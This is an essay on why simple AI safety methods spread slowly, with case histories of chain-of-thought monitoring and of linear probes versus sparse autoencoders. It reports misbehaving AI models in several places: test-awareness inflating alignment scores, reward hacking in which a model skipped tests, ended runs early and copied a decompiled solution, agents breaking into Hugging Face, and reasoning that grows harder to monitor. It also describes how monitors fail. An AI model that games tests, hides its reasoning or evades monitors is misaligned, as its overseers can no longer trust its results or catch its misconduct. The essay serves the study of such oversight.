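# Why Simple Methodological Ideas Struggle to Gain Uptake in AI Safety Research

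## What counts as a simple method, and what it means for one to be taken up

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse, error, or the pursuit of something their developers never intended. Much of this research produces methods for testing systems, monitoring them while they run, or changing how they behave. Some methods are simple enough to describe in a sentence, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, leaving text about dangerous subjects out of its training data, or printing an error bar next to a test score. People who favour simple methods complain that colleagues overlook these methods for years, or keep proposing them afresh, while more complicated work gets the attention.

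That would be odd if true, because research on new practices usually finds the opposite. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Everett Rogers (1983) surveyed more than 3,000 publications on how farmers, villagers, hospitals and others take up new things. He defined an innovation's complexity as how difficult people think it is "to understand and use", and concluded that innovations seen as more complex spread more slowly. In one study of farm innovations, only the advantage over the old practice was more strongly related to the speed of adoption. Another study found that complexity partly explained why canasta and television spread at different rates in different social classes. Canasta players had to learn the rules of the card game from other players, while television owners only had to turn a knob. Rogers thought the evidence "far from conclusive", but on his account a one-sentence method should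 spread quickly.

Part of the puzzle is that "understand and use" describes two things, which go together for a television but may not for a research method. A procedure that anyone can grasp in ten seconds may take months of computing to carry out. Researchers also gain something different from adopting an innovation. An Iowa farmer who planted hybrid corn made more money, and nobody expected him to have thought of it first. A researcher who borrows a one-line method may get better results, but a research career depends on contributions that look new. A method is also nearly all information, with little equipment, and Rogers observed that innovations of that kind are harder to see in use and usually spread more slowly.

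### Simple to state, cheap to carry out

A method is simple if it has few parts and a competent researcher could describe it in a sentence or two. This definition doesn't cover the resources needed to use the method, which take some background on language models to explain.

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Developers first adjust these numbers in pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which the network learns to predict a huge amount of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for example by teaching it to follow instructions. When the finished model processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, which a researcher with access to the model's internals can record or alter. A baseline is the simple method that a researcher compares a new method with. Without a baseline,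 a researcher can't tell from a good score whether the new method's extra parts were needed.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, 2025) gives an example that uses most of these terms. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it picked the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented "this is a test", then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%. The field had put considerable effort into sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite activations as a combination of features from a large dictionary, but they did not beat this subtraction.

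Such cases led Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what goes on inside models, to adopt a rule it calls "method minimalism". Under this rule, researchers start with the simplest method that could work and add complexity only once the baselines have failed. Some researchers elsewhere don't think this rule is enough to judge a method. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* proposes judging methods separately on how well they help us understand a model and how much they improve some practical result, since a method can reveal real structure without beating a simple baseline on a safety task. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of understanding networks fully. If these critics are right, a complicated method may still be worth building even when a simple one beats it on a particular task.

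Subtracting a direction and removing dangerous text before pretraining are both easy to describe, but they differ in how hard they are to test. Subtracting a direction takes little compute for someone with access to the model, while a proper test of removing the text requires pretraining a model from scratch. A single explanation of why "simple ideas" are or aren't taken up will therefore probably be wrong about at least one of them.

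### Ignored, rediscovered, adopted by some

Uptake is the process by which an idea goes from being stated, to being tested, to being used routinely by people other than its authors. Complaints about neglect tend to conflate several ways this can fail. Researchers may ignore a method, so that hardly anyone tries it. They may rediscover it without building on the earlier statement. Or one part of the field may use it routinely while another part knows about it but doesn't use it. Researchers might rediscover an idea because nobody read the old forum post that stated it, but that wouldn't explain why people leave out a step that every statistics course teaches.

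Delayed recognition is when a work gets little attention for a long time and is widely used afterwards. Citation studies have measured how common it is across the sciences. For a method, three dates are more informative than a citation curve. The first statement is when someone proposed the method in a form that another person could have acted on. The first test is when someone ran it and reported the results. The first routine use is when people other than its authors began to apply it without treating it as an experiment.

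When a method is proposed long before anyone tests it, the reason is often cost or missing technology. Researchers could not read a model's written reasoning, for example, until models produced some. A long delay between the test and routine use suggests habit, incentives or reasonable doubts about the test. All of these dates are approximate, because a generous reader can usually find an earlier statement of almost any idea, and routine use is documented mainly where an organisation publishes its procedures.

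### Where the work appears

The first statement of an idea is especially hard to date in AI safety because the field publishes in so many places. LessWrong is a public forum where readers vote on posts, and a post's total score, called karma, affects how many other people see it. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for work on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting systems to pursue the goals people intend. Only approved members post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Neither site requires experiments or a survey of earlier work, and a post mostly has to interest readers in the week it appears.

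Even donors can use karma as a proxy for quality. In *Retroactive funding for Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches*, Chris Leong asked donors to pay for a 2023 forum post he had already written. One donor, Austin Chen, gave $100 but said he could not tell whether the post was worth $100 or $10,000. The strongest signals he could find were its fairly high karma and engagement from a researcher, Joseph Bloom.

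Papers usually go first to arXiv, a free public archive whose moderators check that a submission is on topic and scholarly in form but do not referee it. At large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, several reviewers score each paper, partly on originality, so a simple method is most likely to be penalized for its simplicity there. Reviewers for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* instead judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. A paper may go through more than one of these venues. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and elsewhere, appeared on arXiv in January 2025, and the journal version followed in September.

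AI companies also publish on their own blogs, where they choose what to show without outside review. Their researchers use the forums too, partly because it is quick. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented his team's change of direction to an audience one day after posting it online. The drawback of this speed is that a conference reviewer may never have seen the forum post where an idea first appeared, and a forum reader may not know that a laboratory has been using the idea for a year.

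### Too clever, or too easy?

The post that Leong wanted funding for urged readers not to dismiss simple approaches to alignment. He recalled that when he first took an interest in the field, people believed progress required a genius. The belief had weakened since, but he thought it still led people to overcomplicate. He also warned against the sensible-sounding argument that if a simple path led anywhere, someone would have taken it by now. In response, he listed recent successes, including a plain classifier that predicts whether a model has just lied from its answers to follow-up questions, and contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. He granted that the details and the checking took a lot of work, and that the field might just be at a stage where easy gains are available.

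A list of successes leaves out the simple ideas that failed, so it cannot show how likely a simple idea is to succeed. The post argued for simple methods and did very well on the forum. This counts slightly against the view that the forum looks down on such methods, though voting for them takes less effort than using them. Leong suspected that the post might be overrated, because a post saying that alignment is easier than people think was more likely to become popular. Bloom objected that the field had plenty of ambitious, optimistic people and that other posts had already made the case.

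*Against Deep Ideas*, another forum post, attributes the problem to what researchers enjoy. If two projects have about equal prospects but one sounds profound and the other boring, people talk more about the profound one, so more people hear of it and it gets more effort than its prospects justify. This holds even if alignment eventually needs a profound idea, because any particular one will probably fail, and the field would do better to try many than to crowd into a few. The post names two research programmes that had received a lot of thought without clear successes. One is natural abstractions, the hypothesis that very different minds will settle on the same high-level concepts. The other is heuristic arguments, an attempt to formalise informal reasoning about what a network will do.

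The weak point is the phrase "equal prospects". Nobody can observe a project's prospects directly, and a sense of depth might be a decent clue to them, since an idea that feels deep often touches on something general. Following that clue is a bias only to the extent that people overweight it. The post doesn't measure how much weight people give the clue or how reliable it is. A statistical argument does support the post, though, because the idea that looks most profound among many will, on average, turn out less good than it looked.

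John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) makes nearly the opposite complaint. Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under the streetlight because he can see there. He attributes this to a selection effect, which he illustrates with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that humans rely on. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to another line of work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets some small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. Across a whole field, Wentworth argues, this leaves mostly people working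 on things that were easy to make progress on, whether or not those things are valuable. He adds that people who get stuck on a hard question tend to turn by reflex to an easier one and justify the switch afterwards.

He says openly that he takes the diagnosis as given and models only its causes. He also notes that the selection effect would operate even if the easy problems happened to be the right ones. A later reviewer of the post replied that much of this supposed streetlight searching is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. That objection is fair, and the Alice and Bob story can't be used to answer it, because Bob's work is worthless by assumption.

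Leong thinks the field is too fond of difficult methods, while Wentworth thinks it is too fond of easy problems. These criticisms are compatible, because a hard problem can have a simple method. Getting an accurate measurement from a model that can detect that it is being tested is a hard problem, and the best method anyone had for it was a subtraction. Researchers also use complicated methods on easier problems. Nanda writes that his team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that scored better on approximation error, without a clear idea of what a better score meant. A field could easily make both mistakes at once by building intricate methods for problems it chose because they come with a metric.

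Still, some of the disagreement is real. Leong wanted to free newcomers from the belief that they had to be brilliant. Wentworth wants recruits with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, and would probably say that most of Leong's success stories address problems that are easy to work on instead of the ones that need solving.

The two explanations also imply different histories. If a taste for depth decides which methods are taken up, a simple method should be neglected in favour of an elaborate rival even when it takes almost no resources to try. If Wentworth's selection effect decides it, a method should spread once it gives someone a visible result within a few months, and the neglected methods should be those that take many resources to test. Rogers leans towards the second, because he thought people adopt faster what they can try on a small scale and what shows visible results, though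 the support for those two generalisations was weaker than for the one about complexity.

### The hindsight problem

All of these arguments draw on remembered examples, and people remember a neglected idea mainly when it later worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field receives 1,000 simple proposals. It rightly ignores 950 useless ones, takes up 40 good ones and misses 10 good ones. Twenty years later, the 10 are famous examples of experts' blindness, and nobody can name any of the 950. Every famous example would be a case of neglect, even though the field judged 99% of its proposals correctly. The field would also have missed a fifth of the good ones. Which figure matters more depends on how valuable the 10 were. The stories aren't enough to calculate either figure, because that requires counting ideas that nobody wrote down.

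In the chapter *Contributions and Criticisms of Diffusion Research*, Rogers made a related criticism of his own discipline. Innovations that spread leave a record to study and rejected ones leave hardly any trace, so his colleagues had learned a lot about rapid adoption and little about rejection. They had also come to assume that everyone should adopt every innovation, though people who declined often had good reasons. Rapid adoption is also weak evidence that an innovation is good. The number of CAT scanners in the United States rose from 6 in 1973 to 1,471 in 1980, and a congressional office concluded that this had happened without detailed proof that they were safe and effective.

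His remedies were to study an innovation while it is still spreading, and to compare one that failed with one that succeeded among the same people. For simple methods in AI safety, that means looking at those that caught on at once as well as those that were slow to catch on, and at any that caught on and then disappointed. It also means comparing simple methods with the complicated ones that nobody took up, which complaints about neglect rarely do.

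## Reading the model's written reasoning: from a 2022 forum post to standard practice

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers first asked models for it because it improved answers to hard problems. It also allows chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or a second model reads the reasoning and flags signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on the task. The second model needs no special training and can start with a short instruction about what to look for.

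Peter Hase and Christopher Potts wrote a short history of the idea for the Stanford AI Lab in 2026. They were puzzled by how mature the topic already seemed. The term "CoT monitoring" first appeared on arXiv in March 2025, and four months later 41 authors published a joint agenda for it, the kind of paper that usually follows years of slow progress. They concluded that the topic was older than its name. In 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argued for monitoring models in operation because earlier tests may not reveal rare hazards. Separately, since at least 2017, language researchers had been building models that wrote a rationale before the answer, partly so that people could check whether a model was right for the right reasons.

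Hase and Potts credit a 2023 workshop paper about an agent called AutoGPT with the first working monitor, and a forum post by Tamera Lanham with an earlier statement of the idea. They suspect that the idea really spread through conversations among researchers, probably around San Francisco and London, which nobody can now trace.

### The post and its first condition

On 3 August 2022, Lanham posted *Externalized Reasoning Oversight* on LessWrong. She proposed having a language model write out its reasoning so that it could be overseen. Automated tools, possibly simpler than the model they monitored, would scan the reasoning in real time for things like deception or power-seeking, and would stop the action and raise an alarm if they found any. Another researcher could have acted on the description at the time, and companies now do something very close to it, so the post can fairly be called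 a first statement of the method.

But Lanham did not think anyone should rely on such a scanner yet. Researchers first had to develop tests of whether the written reasoning was authentic, meaning that it actually led to the answer and left out nothing important. If existing models failed, researchers would have to build models that passed. She was working on the tests herself and described them as far from foolproof.

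The post received 130 karma and 23 comments, several of them long and critical. One reader pointed out that people rationalise decisions even in their private thoughts, and asked what would stop a language model from doing the same. Another suspected that checking authenticity in general was as hard as eliciting latent knowledge, the problem the fictional Alice gave up on. A third argued that humans mostly wipe out species by changing their environment, without thinking about the species at all, and that an AI that destroyed us as a side effect might likewise never have a thought worth flagging. Lanham replied that she was only trying to deal with reasoning that people would disapprove of, and that other dangers would remain. Another concern was that a model that has to explain itself may lose out to one that doesn't.

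### Doubts about whether the text drives the answer

Within a year, Lanham and 29 co-authors published a paper from Anthropic that took up her first condition. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) defined reasoning as faithful if it reflected the process by which the model actually reached its answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so the researchers altered the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. In one experiment, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't using the reasoning. In another, they paraphrased the reasoning to test whether its exact wording carried information that a human reader would miss, and found little sign that it did.

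Lanham, Chen and colleagues got less comforting results from the first kind of test. Models relied heavily on their reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. In her forum summary, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Lanham reported that larger models also tended to ignore their reasoning more often than smaller ones. That was a bad sign for a safety method, because people most wanted to monitor the larger models. In the comments, a co-author wrote that the teams behind this research had been shifting away from chain-of-thought work and thought they had good reason to.

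Another commenter asked whether the trend with model size partly reflected how well the models did the task. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) examined this question with other families of models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. The trend was measured by comparing a model's answers with and without written reasoning, and taking a changed answer as a sign that the reasoning mattered. Suppose a large model knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra. It will answer "Canberra" either way, so its reasoning will be counted as unfaithful. A small model that is half guessing may change its answer for no good reason and look faithful.

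Small models were very sensitive to the order of the answer options, so Bentham and colleagues compared the changes in answers caused by reasoning with those expected from shuffling the options alone. The original measure had reproduced the earlier pattern, in which faithfulness first rises with model size and then falls. With the correction, the pattern disappeared and the unfaithfulness score tracked accuracy. This greatly weakens the most discouraging result, though it doesn't show that large models reason faithfully.

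### A monitor for AutoGPT

A researcher can build a monitor and see what it catches without settling any of this. Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues did so in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (November 2023). They worked with AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work through a task on its own by issuing commands, such as opening a web page or running a file. Before each command, the model writes "thoughts", which include its reasoning, a plan and some self-criticism. The team, which included AutoGPT developers, wanted to test the agent on the open internet every day without it doing anything irreversible.

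Their monitor was GPT-3.5, a cheap OpenAI model. It read the task, the agent's thoughts and the proposed command, and gave a score from 0 to 100 for how safe and relevant the action looked. A score below a threshold stopped the test. To evaluate the monitor, the researchers took 1,965 outputs from earlier AutoGPT runs. They read 100, found one off-task output and no unsafe ones, and so labelled the whole set as fine. They then wrote 57 bad outputs by hand, 30 unsafe and 27 off-task, and used these to replace 30% of the originals.

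On the held-out test data, the monitor caught 98.3% of the bad outputs, and 82.1% of the outputs it flagged were actually bad. These are good results for a cheap model and a prompt. But 30% of 1,965 is about 590, so each handwritten output must have appeared around ten times on average, and the test contained much less variety than you would expect from its size.

The experiment is also weaker evidence for the value of reading written reasoning than its place in the history implies. It shows that a model can monitor an agent whose thoughts it can read, but not that the thoughts helped. Hase and Potts write that monitoring the thoughts improved the detection of unsafe behaviour. Naihin and colleagues removed nine components of their monitor, one at a time, but none of these trials hid the thoughts while leaving the commands visible. The closest trial removed the agent's previous output, which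 contains both, and this lowered precision from 82.1% to 77.4%. Several other removals made the monitor better.

Even if the researchers had run the missing comparison, the result would have been hard to interpret. They had written the unsafe AutoGPT outputs themselves, including the thoughts. They needed to know whether a model that misbehaves on its own reveals this in its written thoughts, but AutoGPT had not misbehaved enough to test that.

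### OpenAI's comparison

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described misbehavior in a reasoning model they were training, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Reasoning models learn through trial and error to write long chains of thought before they act. This one had to write code that would pass automatic tests, and it found ways to pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. One trick ended the program before all the tests had run, and another made the system skip tests. Both spread to nearly every training task.

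The researchers gave GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, a simple instruction to look for this kind of cheating. One version of the monitor saw only the agent's actions, and the other also saw its chain of thought. The researchers could check both against a plain text search, because the two tricks were easy to find once somebody knew about them.

| What the monitor saw | Caught: ending the program early | Caught: skipping tests | Caught: both together | Precision |
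|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

When the monitor could read the reasoning, the share of cases it missed fell from 40% to 5%. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, looks slightly worse, but the text search detected only two tricks, so any other real cheating the monitor flagged counted as a false alarm. The agent did cheat in other ways. In one case it found a compiled copy of the reference solution that someone had left in the task by mistake, decompiled it and copied the code.

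The monitor also ran live during training. It noticed the test-skipping trick before the researchers did, and the other trick at about the same time as they did. Baker and colleagues admit that people would probably have caught both tricks soon anyway because they were so widespread. The result covers one agent in one kind of task, and it comes from the company that trained the agent. But it provided the missing comparison, on misbehaviour that nobody had staged. The study also found that training a model against such a monitor can make the model's reasoning less informative.

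*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the agenda paper, followed four months later, written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several non-profits. It gave two reasons to expect that monitoring would work. The first is that models tend to write down what they are doing even when they don't have to. The second is that the way they are built forces them to write things down when a task takes many steps. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, which limits how many steps it can do in a row. For a longer sequence, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as a person uses paper for long division.

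If the most serious kinds of misbehaviour require long planning, some of that planning should appear in the model's written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues cautioned that some dangerous actions may need hardly any reasoning, and that a model could write down an innocent part of its reasoning and keep the rest internal. They recommended monitoring as an addition to other safety work, not a replacement for it. They also asked developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding what to release.

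### Why it took until 2025

The AutoGPT monitor came fifteen months after Lanham's post, and OpenAI's study came sixteen months after that. The idea may have been overlooked because it first appeared on a forum, and the citations seem to support this. Naihin and colleagues' monitor does what the third part of the post describes, but they do not cite the post, so the monitor looks like a rediscovery. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Korbak and colleagues cite it either, although the 2025 agenda's name for its central claim, the "externalized reasoning property", is very close to Lanham's phrase.

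But both 2025 papers cite the faithfulness paper that Lanham led, and both cite other Alignment Forum posts, so their authors do read forums. Some of them also knew about her idea. In the 2022 post, Lanham thanked Leo Gao, a co-author of OpenAI's study, for conversations about her work. She also thanked Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans, who both co-wrote the agenda. Naihin and colleagues published more formally, on arXiv and at a workshop of a major conference, but neither 2025 paper cites their work either. Lanham may have received less credit than she deserved, but people who later worked on the method had heard the idea directly from her.

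The doubts are a better explanation, at least for 2023 and 2024. Lanham had made faithfulness a condition from the start, and when she tested it, she found that it depended on the task and probably got worse with scale. Moving to other work was a reasonable response. But if the doubts had been the main obstacle, someone would probably have resolved them before the method spread, and no one did. In 2025 Anthropic gave reasoning models a hint about the answer to a question and checked whether their use of it showed up in their written reasoning. The results were again partly negative, yet the method became widely used that same year.

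Baker and colleagues argued that a monitor needs only enough information to predict the particular behaviour one is worried about, not a faithful record of everything the model computes. A student's notes may leave out most of her thinking and still include "copy the answer from Ben". The doubts about faithfulness were sound, but they concerned a stricter requirement than the method had. The faithfulness experiments also mostly used multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without its written reasoning, so they told people little about an agent spending an hour on a programming task.

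Hase and Potts lean towards the remaining explanation, that the method had to wait for suitable models, though they say the record can't settle it. OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Six days later, a large review of earlier experiments found that for models up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing out the reasoning mostly didn't help outside mathematics, logic and coding. If the reasoning made little difference to what a model could do, there was less point in protecting it. After o1, the number of papers on the topic under its present name rose from zero to about 30 in a year. Korbak, who co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, recalled in a talk that ten years earlier researchers had expected capable agents to think in vectors that nobody could read. He said it was luck that they think in language instead.

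The dates fit this explanation well. By March 2025, Baker and colleagues were already describing monitoring the chains of thought of deployed models as "standard practice" among AI companies, citing the system card for o1, which reports monitoring for deception, and the one for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So the companies began monitoring almost as soon as they had models of this kind, before anyone had published a comparison showing how much it helped.

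Waiting for the models isn't the whole explanation, because AutoGPT was writing down its thoughts in 2023 and a team built a monitor for it. Researchers were also waiting for unsafe behaviour to catch. A research group in 2023 had to invent its examples, whereas OpenAI's model in 2025 produced many and wrote out its intention alongside them. Once a monitor could produce a visible result in an afternoon, hardly anyone needed persuading. This fits Wentworth's selection effect better than a general distaste for simple ideas. The idea took around two years to go from first statement to use, and for most of that time there were sensible reasons to hesitate.

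### Practice in late 2026

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who worked with Neel Nanda, call "just read the chain of thought" one of the best safety techniques available. They write that it works so well that it is hard to tell whether newer methods improve on it, and they released nine tasks meant to make progress measurable. The method is now common enough that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published an issue brief explaining it.

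A company can routinely monitor its models' written reasoning and still not do so in a case where it matters. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

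Davies and Bearman also checked how far Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed the agenda's advice about disclosure, using documents published up to mid-October 2026. They looked for five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design
- whether the reasoning is readable
- whether it is faithful
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
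- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than without it

All three companies received full marks on the last item and partial marks on the other four. In March 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first to report that last figure as part of a normal release, within a year of the 2025 study that made the same comparison. The companies still use different tasks and definitions, so their figures are hard to compare, and outsiders mostly cannot repeat the tests.

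Such figures are also easy to overinterpret. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that a model's reasoning can be visible, faithful or useful for catching bad behaviour, and that evidence for one of these properties doesn't establish another. In one of their two small supporting case studies, models analysed computer code for security flaws. Linear probes, another kind of monitor that needs little compute, recovered the steps of the reasoning from one model's activations. Interfering with the direction that a probe had found sometimes changed the model's verdict, which is some evidence that the stated reasoning mattered. Yet a jury of three language models, which saw the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, graded that model's analyses correctly only 42% of the time, compared with the 53%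 it would have scored by always answering "correct".

The other case had the opposite result. A monitor identified when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, but seven different analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the reasoning was useful. Li and colleagues want developers to state which of these properties they are claiming and which steps in the argument they are assuming.

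Monitors can also look better than they are when they know the right answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave eight monitors 237 worked solutions to hard physics problems and asked them to find errors. The monitors averaged 0.637 without the reference answer and 0.796 with it, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But the reference answer mainly helped with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where monitors caught about 30 percentage points more of the errors. They showed no sign of improvement on solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which are the closest match to a model that cheats its way to a passing test. Only 24 solutions were of this kind, so the estimate is rough. Physics mistakes are also harder to spot than a model announcing that it will skip the tests, so 0.637 probably understates how well monitors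 detect open cheating.

The best theoretical support for the method was that models need to write to think through hard problems. This seems to be getting less true, which is the largest threat to the method. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", and that it could do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. As Davies and Bearman note, the disclosure about Astra drew a lot of criticism, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

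## Linear probes and sparse autoencoders: the plain method that won the comparison

When a model writes down less of its reasoning, a monitor can still read its activations. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the activations to classify whether some property is present. But much of the effort to read activations in 2023 and 2024 went into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are far more complex. When researchers compared the two methods in early 2025, linear probes mostly performed better.

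Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, credit the probe to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. The date is approximate, since Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace similar experiments in language research back to 2015. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers trained probes on a series of models to see whether the activations contained information such as word classes or sentence length. The probe thus became a routine research tool in about three years, but it took much longer for anyone to use it as the standard that an SAE had to beat, or as a safety monitor in a product.

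### How a probe draws its line

Suppose we want to know whether a user's request is harmful. We run the model on requests that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, x. The probe has one weight for each number, w, plus an offset, b, and computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot stands for multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The logistic function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the request is harmful. Training adjusts w and b until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. This is logistic regression, a standard method taught in statistics courses.

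An even simpler variant skips the fitting. It subtracts the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and uses the difference as w. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (2, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 1) for harmless ones. Then w is (2, 0). The midpoint between the averages, (1, 1), scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, so 2 is a natural threshold. A new request with activation (1.5, 3) scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 = 3, so the classifier flags it. The activation's second number is unusual, but it doesn't affect the score because the two classes have the same average there. With an offset of −2, the logistic function converts this score to a probability of about 0.73.

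Logistic regression and the difference in means can give different directions from the same data. Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the labels, even if that separation relies partly on accidents of the dataset. The difference in means is the direction from the average of one group to the average of the other. The choice matters for steering, where researchers add or subtract a direction in the activations to change how the model behaves. The subtraction that stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests was this kind of steering.

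Both versions share a serious limitation, which is that somebody has to decide what to look for and collect examples of it.

### A dictionary that nobody has to write

SAEs were supposed to remove that limitation. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, with each feature having its own direction in activation space and only a few features active at any time. If so, researchers should be able to recover the features by searching for a large dictionary of directions that can rebuild any activation from a few entries at a time.

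An SAE does this with a small network in two parts. The encoder turns the activation x into a long list of feature strengths, z, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds them up to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ, and it pushes the network to use few features. Some later designs limit the number of active features directly.

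The activation (1.5, 3) shows how the penalty shapes the dictionary. If the dictionary contains only the two axes, rebuilding this activation takes strengths of 1.5 and 3, for a penalty of 4.5λ. If it also has an entry of length 1 pointing straight at (1.5, 3), that entry alone is enough, at a strength of about 3.35 and a penalty of about 3.35λ. If many activations lie in this direction, training will tend to create the entry without anyone specifying what it means. Afterwards a person, or more often another language model, reads the texts that activate the feature and labels it.

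People found this exciting because an SAE might turn up a dangerous concept that nobody had thought to collect examples of, and some researchers hoped for a complete inventory of what a model represents. Early results were also encouraging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two teams found readable features in small models in 2023, including features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and that later work scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

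SAEs also gave researchers something to improve. Nobody has a list of the features a model uses, so researchers judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight designs that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024. A new design could beat the last one on this measure within months, which is the kind of visible progress that Wentworth's selection effect favors. Linear probes weren't part of this comparison because they don't reconstruct activations.

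### 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues chose to test SAEs on probing because they wanted a task where success would be hard to fake. They reasoned that if SAE features are meaningful concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should have an advantage when the data are poor, because it has fewer accidental patterns to fit.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. One task was to tell whether a headline had made the front page, and another was to tell whether one sentence followed logically from another. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared the results with those of five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

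Their "quiver of arrows" design imitates someone solving a practical problem. That person tries the five ordinary methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and scores it on separate test data, then repeats the process with SAE probes added to the collection. If SAE probes offer anything, the second score should be higher. This design avoids the easy mistake of training probes on dozens of SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data.

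With plenty of clean data, the selection picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score went down slightly, as expected, since an SAE loses some information. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class as rare as 5%. In two further conditions the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. The SAE probe did worse when they flipped some labels at random, and often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

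In one failure of the last kind, a feature that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. On French translations, the score dropped to 0.64 and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it was closer to representing the English words than the concept of a living room.

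Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into a 2024 result from a team at Anthropic, which had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. The Anthropic team had combined evidence from every word of the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last word. When they gave the SAE probes the whole text, the share of datasets on which these probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added an ordinary probe that also used the whole text and gave more weight to the relevant words, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline. They write that several of their own early conclusions in favour of SAEs also failed to hold against stronger baselines.

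### Detecting harmful intent

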